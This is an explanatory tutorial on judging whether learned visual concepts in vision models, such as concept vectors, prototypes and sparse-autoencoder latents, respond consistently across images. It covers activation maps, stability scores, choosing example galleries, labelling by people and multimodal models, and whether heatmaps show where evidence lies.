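# Checking whether a learned visual concept is stable across images

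## Visual concepts, their activation maps and the meanings of stability

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output such as a class label, a set of boxes around objects, or a vector that other software can compare with text. Between the pixels and the output are many layers of intermediate numbers that nobody assigned meanings to. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent, often by naming one part of a layer "beak" or "stripes", for example. They call such a part a concept, meaning a unit, direction or prototype inside the model that people treat as representing one kind of visual content.

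The name given to a visual concept is a prediction about images nobody has inspected. Someone who labels a unit "beak" after looking at nine pictures of birds expects it to respond to a beak in the tenth. If the unit responds to beaks in some pictures and twigs in others, explanations that cite "beak" will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can tell from the name which ones. To check the name, a researcher has to find out where in each image the concept is active and what is there. The basic tool for this is the activation map, a grid showing how strongly the concept is active at each position of a model layer for one image.

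### From pixels to a grid of feature vectors

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. A layer with D filters produces D grids of the same size, which are stacked to form the layer's feature map, with height H, width W and depth D. The D numbers at one position form that position's feature vector. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, and the grid usually shrinks. For example, ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a final grid of 7 by 7.

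The receptive field of a position in an activation map is the region of the input image that can influence it. This region is larger than the square directly beneath the position, and it grows with depth. It covers 3 by 3 pixels after one 3 by 3 filter and 5 by 5 after a second, and in the last layers of a deep network it can span the whole image.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, the patch token. In each layer, attention then updates every token by adding a weighted mixture of the others. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with two such encoders, SigLIP, which was trained on images with their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. SigLIP cuts a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. DINOv2 has 257 tokens, with 256 patch tokens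 in a 16 by 16 grid and one class token for the whole image. Dropping the class token and arranging the patch tokens in their original grid gives the same kind of object as a convolutional feature map. But attention mixes all positions from the first layer on, so every token's receptive field is the entire image, and a strong value at one position does not prove that the evidence for it lies there.

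### Five things called a concept

The simplest candidate is a single channel, whose activation map is the grid that the network has already computed. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) points out that one neuron can encode several concepts and one concept can spread over several neurons. The other candidates are partly attempts to avoid these problems.

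To learn a concept activation vector (CAV), a researcher collects images labelled as showing a concept, such as stripes, and images labelled as not showing it, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights are the CAV, which serves as the direction for "stripes". If the CAV has one weight per channel, its dot product with the feature vector at each position gives an activation map. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, note that the original method has a weight for every channel at every position. A CAV of that size gives one score for the whole image rather than a map.

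Prototypes belong to networks that classify by comparing parts of an image with learned examples. A prototype p is a vector, and the network compares it with the feature vector z at each of the H × W positions. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, give the similarity as

sim(p, z) = log( (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + η) ),

where η is a very small number. With η = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a vector at distance 1 scores 0.7. The similarities, laid out on the grid, are the prototype's activation map.

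A dictionary method learns, without labels, a set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximately rebuilds each feature vector. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), each direction has a latent whose strength on a token x is max(0, w·(x − b) + β), where w, b and β are learned. Stevens and colleagues apply this to each patch of a transformer separately, so a latent's strengths across the patches form its map. Matrix factorisation is an older method that can also produce such maps. For face-spoofing detection, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CPG-PAD*, first found directions from activations averaged over small image crops, then froze them and solved for their coefficients at every position of a full image. The coefficients of one direction over the grid form its map.

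The fifth kind is a unit in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them. Usually the network averages its features over all positions before the bottleneck, so a unit has a value but no location. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) kept the positions by using a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weighted sum at every position, to turn the feature map into one map per concept. Training this layer required a target for every concept at every position. To get these targets, they drew a red circle around each point of a grid on the image and scored the circled image against each concept's name with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match.

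Most of these share the same arithmetic. For example, on a 4 by 4 grid with two channels and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), the activation at each position is 0.6 times the first channel's value plus 0.8 times the second's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0) → 0 | (0, 0) → 0 | (1, 0) → 0.6 | (0, 0) → 0 |
| Row 2 | (0, 0) → 0 | (1, 1) → 1.4 | (3, 4) → 5.0 | (2, 1) → 2.0 |
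| Row 3 | (0, 0) → 0 | (1, 0) → 0.6 | (1, 3) → 3.0 | (0, 1) → 0.8 |
| Row 4 | (2, 1) → 2.0 | (1, 0) → 0.6 | (0, 0) → 0 | (0, 0) → 0 |

Ranking images by a concept requires one score per image, so researchers pool the activation map. The map here has a maximum of 5.0 and a mean of 16.0 / 16 = 1.0. A second image with an activation of 1.0 at all sixteen positions would tie with it under mean pooling but score far lower under maximum pooling. Prototype networks take the maximum, so a single position determines the score. Stevens and colleagues sum a latent's activations over the patches a user marks, and a sum, like a mean, favours content that fills much of the frame.

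To draw the map over a 224 by 224 image, software enlarges it so that each cell covers 56 by 56 pixels. The peak cell then covers pixel rows 57 to 112 and columns 113 to 168. Benou and Riklin Raviv use bilinear interpolation, which puts each value at the centre of its cell and blends linearly between centres. The heatmap's value is therefore 3.5 halfway between the 5.0 and the 2.0 to its right. All 50,176 pixels are computed from sixteen numbers, and the heatmap's smooth edges come from the interpolation, not from outlines in the photograph.

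### What "stable" can mean

Papers call a concept stable in at least five senses, which differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

- Across images, the model stays fixed and the pictures change. A latent that is active on the beaks of sparrows, gulls and parrots alike is stable in this sense.
- Under small perturbations, the picture itself changes slightly. A prototype that matches a bird's beak should still match the beak after someone adds faint noise to the photograph.
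- Across training runs, a researcher fits the concept again from another random start. Two CAVs for "stripes" should then point in nearly the same direction.
- Across layers, the question is whether a "stripes" CAV from a middle layer and one from a late layer support the same conclusion about how the network recognises zebras.
- Across further training, the network itself changes. A wing prototype learned on one set of bird species should still match wings after the network has learned a second set.

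Only stability across images tests whether a concept's name fits a new picture, and the pictures need not look alike. Stevens and colleagues found an SAE latent in CLIP that is active on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. They searched for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a latent that also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The Brazilian pictures alone would not have revealed this difference between the two latents.

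### Agreement between training runs

Run-to-run agreement is easy to confuse with stability across images, because its scores often carry the plain name "stability". Mikriukov and colleagues define theirs as a product:

stability = separability × consistency.

They fit a CAV N times from different starting conditions. Separability is the mean F1 score of the N classifiers on held-out images of the concept and of the other concepts (F1 combines the share of correct detections among all detections with the share of true cases found). Consistency is the mean cosine between the CAVs of all pairs of runs:

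consistency = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ cos(CAVᵢ, CAVⱼ).

With N = 15, that is an average over 105 pairs. In the first layer tested of YOLOv5, an object detector, CAVs with one weight per channel had a consistency of 0.977 and a separability of 0.749, giving a stability of 0.732, the product of the two. Stability was only 0.199 (0.346 × 0.576) for CAVs with a weight for every channel at every position, and 0.223 for CAVs with one weight per position. A likely reason the per-channel CAVs are so consistent is that they have fewer weights to fit from 80 example images. In a middle layer of ResNet, their stability was 0.900 (0.953 × 0.944).

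One of the two factors can be high while the other is much lower. In the seventh YOLOv5 layer, the largest CAVs had an F1 of 0.941 but a mean cosine similarity of 0.664, so clearly different directions sorted the same labelled images almost equally well.

A score of 0.900 does not show which part of an image a CAV responds to. The separability factor uses new images, but a CAV gets a high F1 if its score distinguishes images with the concept from images without it, whatever part of the image produced the score. In the detector experiments, those images were cut-out heads, legs and torsos pasted on random noise, so the CAV was not tested against natural surroundings, which might have confused it. The consistency factor uses no images once the vectors exist.

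Li's experiment shows that concepts with matching directions can differ greatly in what they respond to. An SAE latent has two vectors: an encoder row, which determines which tokens activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to those tokens. Li trained SAEs from different seeds on the same layer and paired each latent with the one in another SAE whose decoder direction matched best. He then removed the latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the vision encoder and recorded the change in the output, and did the same for its partner. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Of 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large.

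The most telling part is a sanity check. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction and shuffled the encoder rows, so that each pair had a cosine of exactly 1 while the partners were active on different tokens. None of the 640 pairs passed. His formula for the mismatch at the edited layer makes the reason plain:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, r the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths and ρ the cosine of their activations over all image tokens. With identical directions and equal strengths the error is 2 − 2ρ, which only falls to 0.25 once ρ reaches 0.875.

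This failure cannot happen with a CAV, because the vector that defines a CAV also computes its activations. But for both CAVs and SAE latents, agreement between runs does not show that a concept has a single meaning. Two runs could yield latents with identical vectors and identical maps that are both active on beaks and lamps. Li planned to test whether latents that pass keep their names in the other SAE, but too few of them could be named from the object annotations to give an answer.

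Runs can also agree simply because they started from the same dictionary. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a type of SAE that builds its dictionary from fixed cluster centres and had a reputation for reproducing well. The runs in the original comparison used the same centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When runs on a small language model had different random starts, their dictionaries ended up about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary SAE.

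Seed agreement is still a reasonable filter for deciding which latents to inspect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents which reappear across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction, while the others individually have little effect. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary method whose matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 across seeds and whose activations correlated at 0.78, averaged over two vision and two language models. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, methods with higher agreement also recovered those directions better. Choi and colleagues caution, however, that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

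### Other layers, later training

For CAVs, the result can depend on the choice of layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs for the same concept disagree between layers, supports the derivation with experiments, and traces conflicting CAV-based explanations to this disagreement. A conclusion about a concept therefore applies only to the layer examined.

Further training can also change a concept. Rymarczyk and colleagues trained prototype networks on bird species in successive batches and measured interpretability concept drift, the average change in a prototype's similarity across all positions of an image after a new batch. They also compared the old and new similarity maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The mean IoU was 0.151 with plain further training and 0.728 with their own method,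 which penalises changes at the positions where an old prototype matched best. Accuracy may not reveal such changes. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, describe models that still classify birds correctly while their attribution maps, which estimate each pixel's contribution, shift from the beak to the foliage behind it.

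Both papers use "drift" to mean change during training. Drifting activation here means activation that lands on different content from one image to the next while the network's weights stay fixed.

### Coherent, entangled, spurious

A concept inspected across images can be judged coherent, entangled or spurious. In a coherent concept, strong and weak activations share one describable content. An entangled concept mixes two or more distinguishable contents, such as beaks and lamps. A spurious concept relies on evidence that its name or the task doesn't warrant, typically the background.

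More than one of these terms can apply to the same concept. A unit named "beak" that is active on foliage in every image is coherent because it responds to one thing, but spurious because that thing is not a beak. A "gull" latent that responds to both white plumage and open water is entangled, and it is also spurious because open water is not part of a gull.

Whether a concept counts as coherent or entangled can depend on how specific a description the researcher wants. Choi and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE latent that responds to beer-related objects in general with five latents from their own dictionary, which divide those objects into narrower groups such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The broad latent is coherent if the description is "beer", but entangled if someone needs to know whether the model has detected a bottle or a full glass.

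## Concept galleries: choosing and reading the example images

Most judgements about whether a concept is coherent start from a gallery, a grid of images chosen for that concept and usually shown with heatmaps. A gallery often has only nine or ten images, while the concept may be active on thousands. A reader's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which images are chosen and how they are displayed.

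### Building a gallery

The procedure has four steps.

1. Score the dataset. Software runs the model on every image, stores the concept's activation map and pools it into one number per image.
2. Select images. The researcher drops the images on which the concept is inactive, ranks the rest by score and picks a few according to some rule.
3. Draw the heatmaps. Software enlarges each selected activation map, or computes an attribution map over the pixels, and lays it over the photograph.
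4. Lay out the grid, ideally with the score and rank under each image and the total number of active images in the heading.

Images can also be ranked by measures other than activation. To decide which concepts to keep, *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) ranked images by relevance, meaning how much a concept adds to the score of a class. A concept can be highly active and still add little to the class score, so ranking by relevance can produce a different gallery from ranking by activation.

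Some concepts have no activation map to show where they appear in an image. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP's class token, so each latent has only one value per image. Viewers have to guess which part of each photograph activated the latent.

### Which images to show

Suppose a concept is active on 1,000 images in a dataset. The 100 strongest are dog faces and the other 900 are rugs. The rule for choosing example images determines whether a reader sees the dog faces, the rugs, or both.

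| Selection rule | Gallery for this concept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest images | Nine dog faces | Leaves out the rest of the ranking |
| Nine random active images | About one dog face and eight rugs on average; no dog face in 39% of draws | Often misses rare content |
| One image from each of ten equal activation bands | One dog face and nine rugs | Can miss content that is rare within a band |
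| One image per cluster of similar images | One dog face and one rug, if the clustering separates them | Hides how common each content is |
| Near-misses with low activation | Dog faces and rugs that barely activate the concept | Only useful beside active images |

The strongest images are often the clearest cases, which makes them a sensible starting point for guessing a concept's name, but they are a poor basis for checking it because they all come from one end of the ranking.

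In a random draw, every active image has the same chance of appearing, so the proportions in the gallery estimate the proportions among all active images. Drawing one random image from each of several activation bands with equal numbers of images allows the same estimate and guarantees that weak responses appear. If the bands differ in size, the researcher has to weight each band by its share of the active images. For example, if the top 100 images are all dogs and the remaining 900 contain none, a gallery with three images from each group is half dogs. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0% = 10% dogs, which is correct.

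Clustering can reveal content that a small random sample would probably miss, but the clusters depend on the features used to compare images. If software clusters whole photographs, it may separate gulls from parrots because the birds look different, even though the concept is active on the beak in both. Printing each cluster's size under its image keeps readers from mistaking a few odd photographs for a large share of the data.

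Near-misses resemble the active images but have low activation. They are useful because the other rules all select active images, which can reveal false alarms but not omissions. For example, Chatzoudis and colleagues found a latent whose strongest images show birds with a white throat and black eyes. When they counted its activations by species, the highest rate was 18 of 30 images, for the ringed kingfisher, and the second highest was 12 of 30. Without looking at the inactive images, we can't tell whether the throat is hidden in them or the latent ignores throats that are plainly visible.

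The same counts also showed a possible false alarm in another latent. Its strongest images were mostly gulls with grey upper parts and white underparts, and it was active on 29 of 30 Western gulls. But it was also active on 23 of 30 mallard ducks, which a gallery of gulls would not reveal. It may be reacting to a plumage colour that mallards share with gulls, or to something else such as water.

### How many images are enough

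If 20% of a concept's active images are off-topic, a random sample of nine contains none of them about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). With 30 images, that chance falls to about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). Getting it below 5% takes 14 images, or 59 if only 5% of the active images are off-topic.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to put an upper limit on the share of off-topic images. If nine randomly chosen images are all on topic, the off-topic share is at most about 28%, at 95% confidence. With thirty images, the limit falls to just under 10%. These limits don't apply to the nine strongest images, because those aren't a random sample. For the dog-and-rug concept, all nine would suggest the name "dog face", which is wrong for 90% of the active images.

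*MACE* makes an early stability claim based on few images. The method learns ten concepts for each class of an image classifier. Kumar and colleagues called a concept stable if its maps looked similar across images of the same class, including images where the animal differed in size, position or orientation. They checked this by eye, using example images in their figures.

Kumar and colleagues added one measurement, for five concepts on ten fox images. A small network turned each concept's map into a vector, and vectors of the same concept lay closer together than vectors of different concepts. This result mainly shows that training worked, because they had trained the network with a loss that pulls together one concept's vectors across images of a class and pushes different concepts apart.

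They had also pruned the concepts beforehand, for instance by dropping a concept if more than five of its ten most relevant images came from another class. Pruning left only two or three useful concepts per class in a network trained on scenes. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain a classifier with good concepts, but it means the published galleries can't show how often the method produces bad ones.

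### Evidence that the strongest examples mislead

The best-known warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, in several datasets. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. For example, one interpretation of neuron 221 involved song titles, but its strongest examples in a set of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences had nothing to do with them. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), gives the average as 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

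In the same way, the dog-and-rug concept's nine strongest images would all be rugs in a collection of furniture photographs without dogs. Similarly, the DINOv2 latent responded to pictures of Brazil, but its strongest ImageNet images were lamps. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which helps with this problem but doesn't show weak activations.

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rules for selecting example images. It uses multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, to interpret the examples. GPT-4.1 was given images on which a concept was active and others on which it was not, and generated a short label. It was then given the label and up to 200 new images, with the concept active on half of them, and identified those showing the labelled concept. The score is the F1 of these answers,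 averaged over concepts, and guessing gives 50%.

| Active images shown to GPT-4.1 | Synthetic faces | Pathology slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, above the 10th percentile of activation | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Random, above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Random, above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The strongest | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| The most mutually similar among the strongest | 64.2 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

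On pathology slides and satellite images, showing the strongest images does about six points worse than drawing from the upper half. The cut-off matters much less, since drawing from nearly the whole active range does almost as well. Meissen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to outliers. For example, a latent for pale tissue staining may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. They add that the strongest images vary too little for a reader to work out what the active images generally have in common.

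Picking the most similar images from a concept's strongest examples makes a gallery look tidy but doesn't improve the labels. This is a reason to distrust a gallery of almost identical images.

For the faces, by contrast, higher thresholds produced better labels. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which has few outliers because software generated every face under controlled settings. Everyday photographs are closer to the pathology and satellite images in this respect, although the study did not include a dataset of them.

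The test counts every active image equally, however weak its activation, so it favours labels that cover weak responses. This is the right standard for judging coherence, but someone who acts only on strong activations could reasonably care more about the highest-ranked images.

### Adding images with low activation

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much contrast helps. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, a gallery for an SAE latent and two new images, and asked which image activates the latent more. The new images were similar overall but differed strongly in the latent's activation. Each setting had 1,000 latents with five pairs each, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier run similar forced-choice tests with people, using images that strongly and weakly activated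 a network unit as references.

Adding images with the lowest activation to those with the highest raised accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and encoder. With DINOv3 features and a dataset of North American birds, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, from 74.7% to 76.9%, probably because its categories are coarser and the images with the highest activation already narrow down the concept.

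These low-activation images were not near-misses, and the evidence on near-misses is less encouraging. Meissen and colleagues tried to obtain near-misses by shifting an active image's representation until the concept was weak, then retrieving the real image closest to the result. On satellite images, labels scored 67.3 with no inactive images, 69.6 with random ones and about 62 with the retrieved ones. On the other two datasets, using the retrieved images was also worse than using no inactive images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images which differ only in the target concept are rare. A retrieved image probably differs in several other ways too, and a reader may mistake one of those differences for the concept.

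Generated near-misses did slightly better than random inactive images on faces (a score of 67.2 against 65.9), where a model can remove a pair of glasses and leave the rest unchanged. They did worse on pathology slides (60.5 against 68.4). It is also unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

It makes sense to use ordinary inactive images while looking for a name for the concept, and to save near-misses for testing that name. By then the reader has a specific claim to check, so the other differences between images are less likely to mislead them.

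Even when a gallery includes low-activation images, it can fit several interpretations. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the images suggested pale tail feathers, but the latent could also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. When they increased the latent's activation inside the encoder and decoded the result into an image, the tail turned whiter. Adding such reconstructions to the galleries raised accuracy on the bird dataset from 73.0% to 74.8%.

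### Crops, colours and layout

A crop around the strongest position makes small details visible but removes the surroundings. If a "beak" concept depends on the branch under the bird, crops of beaks will hide this. A fixed crop size also suits some concepts badly, because concepts vary in extent. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found concepts as small as a bicycle helmet and as extensive as wooden texture. Showing the full image with a heatmap, and adding a crop beside it when the detail is tiny, avoids both problems.

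The colour scale can mislead more than the crop. If two images have activation maps that peak at 5.0 and 0.5, software that scales each image separately divides each map by its own maximum, so both peaks become 1.0 and appear in the same bright red. With one scale for the whole concept, the weaker peak becomes 0.5 / 5.0 = 0.1 and hardly shows. A per-image scale helps show where a weak response falls, but it makes near-misses look like strong detections.

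A single outlier can distort a shared scale. If one activation reaches 50, the peak of 5.0 drops to a tenth of the range and ordinary responses look faint. Setting the top of the scale at, for example, the 99th percentile of the concept's activations prevents this. Printing the peak value under each image is useful with either scale.

The form of the marking may matter as well. Gu and colleagues compared a coloured overlay with contours drawn around the active patches, using 200 latents from the bird dataset. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 70.6% with the overlay and 67.0% with contours. But in another of their comparisons, with 200 latents from the same dataset and encoder, accuracy with the strongest images was only 63.4%, so the choice of latents can shift accuracy more than the choice of marking.

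How the layout of example images affects the labels depends on the images. For the aligned synthetic faces, Meissen and colleagues got better labels by arranging active and inactive images in two grids than by supplying them one at a time (59.9 against 56.1). For satellite images, supplying them one at a time did slightly better (71.1 against 69.4). Using more images helped on all three datasets. Going from one example to 24 raised the score from 48.2 to 60.9 on faces and from 63.4 to 69.7 on satellite images.

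### People rating galleries

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a user study with 38 volunteers to test whether heatmaps make concepts easier to interpret. Their model, FaCT, is an image classifier with built-in SAEs, designed so that the pixel contributions in an attribution map add up to the concept's activation. They sampled 100 SAE concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer, plus 30 channels from each layer for comparison.

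Every gallery showed the ten strongest images. The SAE concepts had two versions, with and without attribution maps, while the channels always had maps. That made 460 galleries, divided among ten groups of participants so that nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Participants rated how interpretable and consistent each concept was on a scale from 1 to 5.

The instructions gave an example of what maps add. Ten images that all contain something black might suggest a concept for the colour black, but that reading is wrong if the map highlights only a small part of each black area.

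Participants rated the SAE concepts well above the channels in both layers. Maps also raised the ratings of SAE concepts, by about half a point for the early layer. A concept for backgrounds rose by 3 points and one for upward-facing curves rose by 2.5, among the largest gains in that layer. Maps plausibly help most with such concepts, because a curve is hard to pick out from ten photographs of unrelated objects.

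In the text, the half point is the average increase for early-layer concepts, but the accompanying chart covers only concepts whose average rating was 2.5 or lower when participants saw the images alone. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not state whether the half point comes from this subset. If it does, regression to the mean could explain part of the increase.

With 38 people answering 46 questions each, every gallery received about four ratings. Some concepts will have fallen below 2.5 only because their raters happened to be strict. Different people rated the version with maps, and on average they would have been less strict.

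Suppose the low-rated concepts averaged 1.9, all concepts averaged 3.0, and 70% of a concept's distance from the overall average persists with new raters. The new raters would give the low-rated concepts an average of 3.0 − 0.7 × 1.1 = 2.23, a gain of 0.33 without any maps. These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect could be large compared with half a point. Averaging the change over all 200 concepts would remove the problem. The gains of 3 and 2.5 points have a similar weakness, because they are the largest among many concepts with few ratings each.

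The comparison between SAE concepts and channels is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this selection, but it still has the limits of top-ten galleries. The dog-and-rug concept, for example, would have earned excellent ratings.

For late-layer concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared the ratings with their C²-score, an automatic measure of whether a concept highlights similar content in different images. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. So the score largely matches people's judgments of which concepts look consistent. But the ratings and the score were both based on strongly activating images, so the match may not extend to weak activations.

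### Language models as readers

A person can rate a few dozen galleries in a sitting, but an SAE may have 16,000 latents. Multimodal models make it feasible to label them all, and the scores from Meissen and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues give some idea of how far to trust the labels.

Meissen and colleagues checked their pipeline on 14 facial attributes with known names. They fitted a direction for each attribute and had GPT-4.1 label it from a gallery. The generated labels scored 85.2, close to the 88.2 for the true names. Most of the labels were right, including "wearing sunglasses" and "closed eyes", but GPT-4.1 labelled the direction for red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the one for dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

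Labels like these can score well because the wrong property tends to occur with the right one. For example, dark hair is visible only when nothing covers it. Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures consistency between a label and a concept's activations, and that a wrong label can score highly if it correlates with the truth.

The scores for SAE latents were also much lower than for the known attributes, at around 70 on real images. Half of the test images were active, so even this score overstates how well the labels would work for concepts that are rarely active. For example, a concept might be active on 1 in 100 images, and its label might accept 70% of the active images and 30% of the inactive ones. Among 10,000 images, that label would accept 70 of the 100 active images and 2,970 inactive ones.

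Gu and colleagues excluded latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so their accuracies provide little evidence about concepts that rely on scenery. They also required the more active image in each pair to be above the 85th percentile of activation, which leaves weak and moderate responses largely untested.

Their experiments suggest keeping the gallery after a model has written the label. For 200 latents from the bird dataset, GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly in 67.3% of pairs when given a description based on the strongest and weakest images, and in 69.4% when it saw the images themselves. With the reconstructions added, the figures were 67.1% and 72.9%. The model could use the extra information in the reconstructions when it saw them, but the single-sentence descriptions did not capture it.

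## Whether the heatmap shows what the concept responds to

Someone who sees in a gallery that the heatmap is bright on the beak may infer that the concept responds to beaks. Published methods often rely on this inference. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced the prototype network ProtoPNet, enlarges a prototype's activation map to the size of the image and draws the smallest box around all pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile. It uses the contents of the box as the picture of the prototype. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) displays a latent's patch activations as a segmentation mask. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes heatmaps of latent strengths as a way to ground concepts in the image.

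The inference relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the value at a grid position depends mainly on the pixels beneath it, that the enlarged map shows no more detail than the grid contains, and that the vector at each position describes its own part of the image.

### Evidence from outside the bright region

The receptive field of a position in a deep layer can span the whole photograph, so the value of a bright heatmap cell over a beak may depend partly on a branch in the corner. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that prototype networks are not robust to image modifications such as JPEG compression. But compression alters the whole image, so it can't show whether the evidence was inside or outside the bright region.

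Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, separated the two by changing only the pixels outside. They define spatial misalignment as

Δ = max over x̄ of ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖,

where f(x) is the feature map of image x, sim(p, f(x)) is the activation map of prototype p, and x̄ is any version of the image that differs from x only outside the region above the map's 90th percentile. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the map.

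Nobody can try every possible change, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one.

1. For each test image, software finds the most active prototype, enlarges its activation map and draws a box b(x) around everything above the 90th percentile.
2. An adversarial attack changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's maximum activation.
3. Software computes the map again and draws a new box, b(x̄).

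Two of the scores compare the maps before and after the attack:

Location Change = 1 − mean of |b(x) ∩ b(x̄)| / |b(x) ∪ b(x̄)|

Activation Change = mean of (g(x) − g(x̄)) / g(x),

where g is the maximum of the activation map. Suppose the first box is 80 by 80 pixels and the second is the same size but 40 pixels further right. They share 40 × 80 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 6,400 + 6,400 − 3,200 = 9,600, so the overlap is 0.33 and the Location Change is 0.67. If the maximum falls from 5.0 to 3.8, the Activation Change is 0.24.

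Sacha and colleagues also trained the networks to reduce the problem, adding a loss that compares a prototype's map on the full image with its map on a copy with everything outside the bright region blanked out. They combined this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The table gives their results on bird photographs, with the best variant for each network after the arrow.

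| Network | Location Change | Activation Change | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 76.4% → 76.5% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 81.6% → 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% |

For a square box, a Location Change of 24% corresponds to a sideways shift of only about 14% of the box's width. Because the 24% is an average, it could also come from many boxes that stay put and a few that move across the image. The attack also reduced ProtoTree's classification accuracy, from 82.5% to 70.4% before the extra training and from 82.9% to 78.0% after it.

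The Activation Change is hard to compare between networks because it depends on how each one computes similarity. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that is steep near a perfect match, so if the distance between a feature vector and the prototype grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity drops by 25%, from 2.40 to 1.79. TesNet instead projects the feature vector onto the prototype, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this explains its low scores. TesNet's 3.4% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its prototypes use less of the surroundings.

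Changing the backbone tests the receptive-field explanation more directly. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet with VGG16, an older network with a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's Activation Change fell from 23.7% to 7.0% before any extra training. Its accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%.

The benchmark tests a bad case, because adversarial noise is unlike anything a camera records. A high score shows that pixels outside the box can move the activation, but not that the water or branches in the original photograph did. A low score may only mean that the attack was too weak.

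### Detail that comes from enlargement

The smooth gradients in a heatmap probably come from enlarging a coarse grid of activations to the size of the image, as *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns. On ResNet's 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a whole beak may fit inside one. A heatmap that seems to follow the beak's curve is therefore no evidence that the concept detects the curve.

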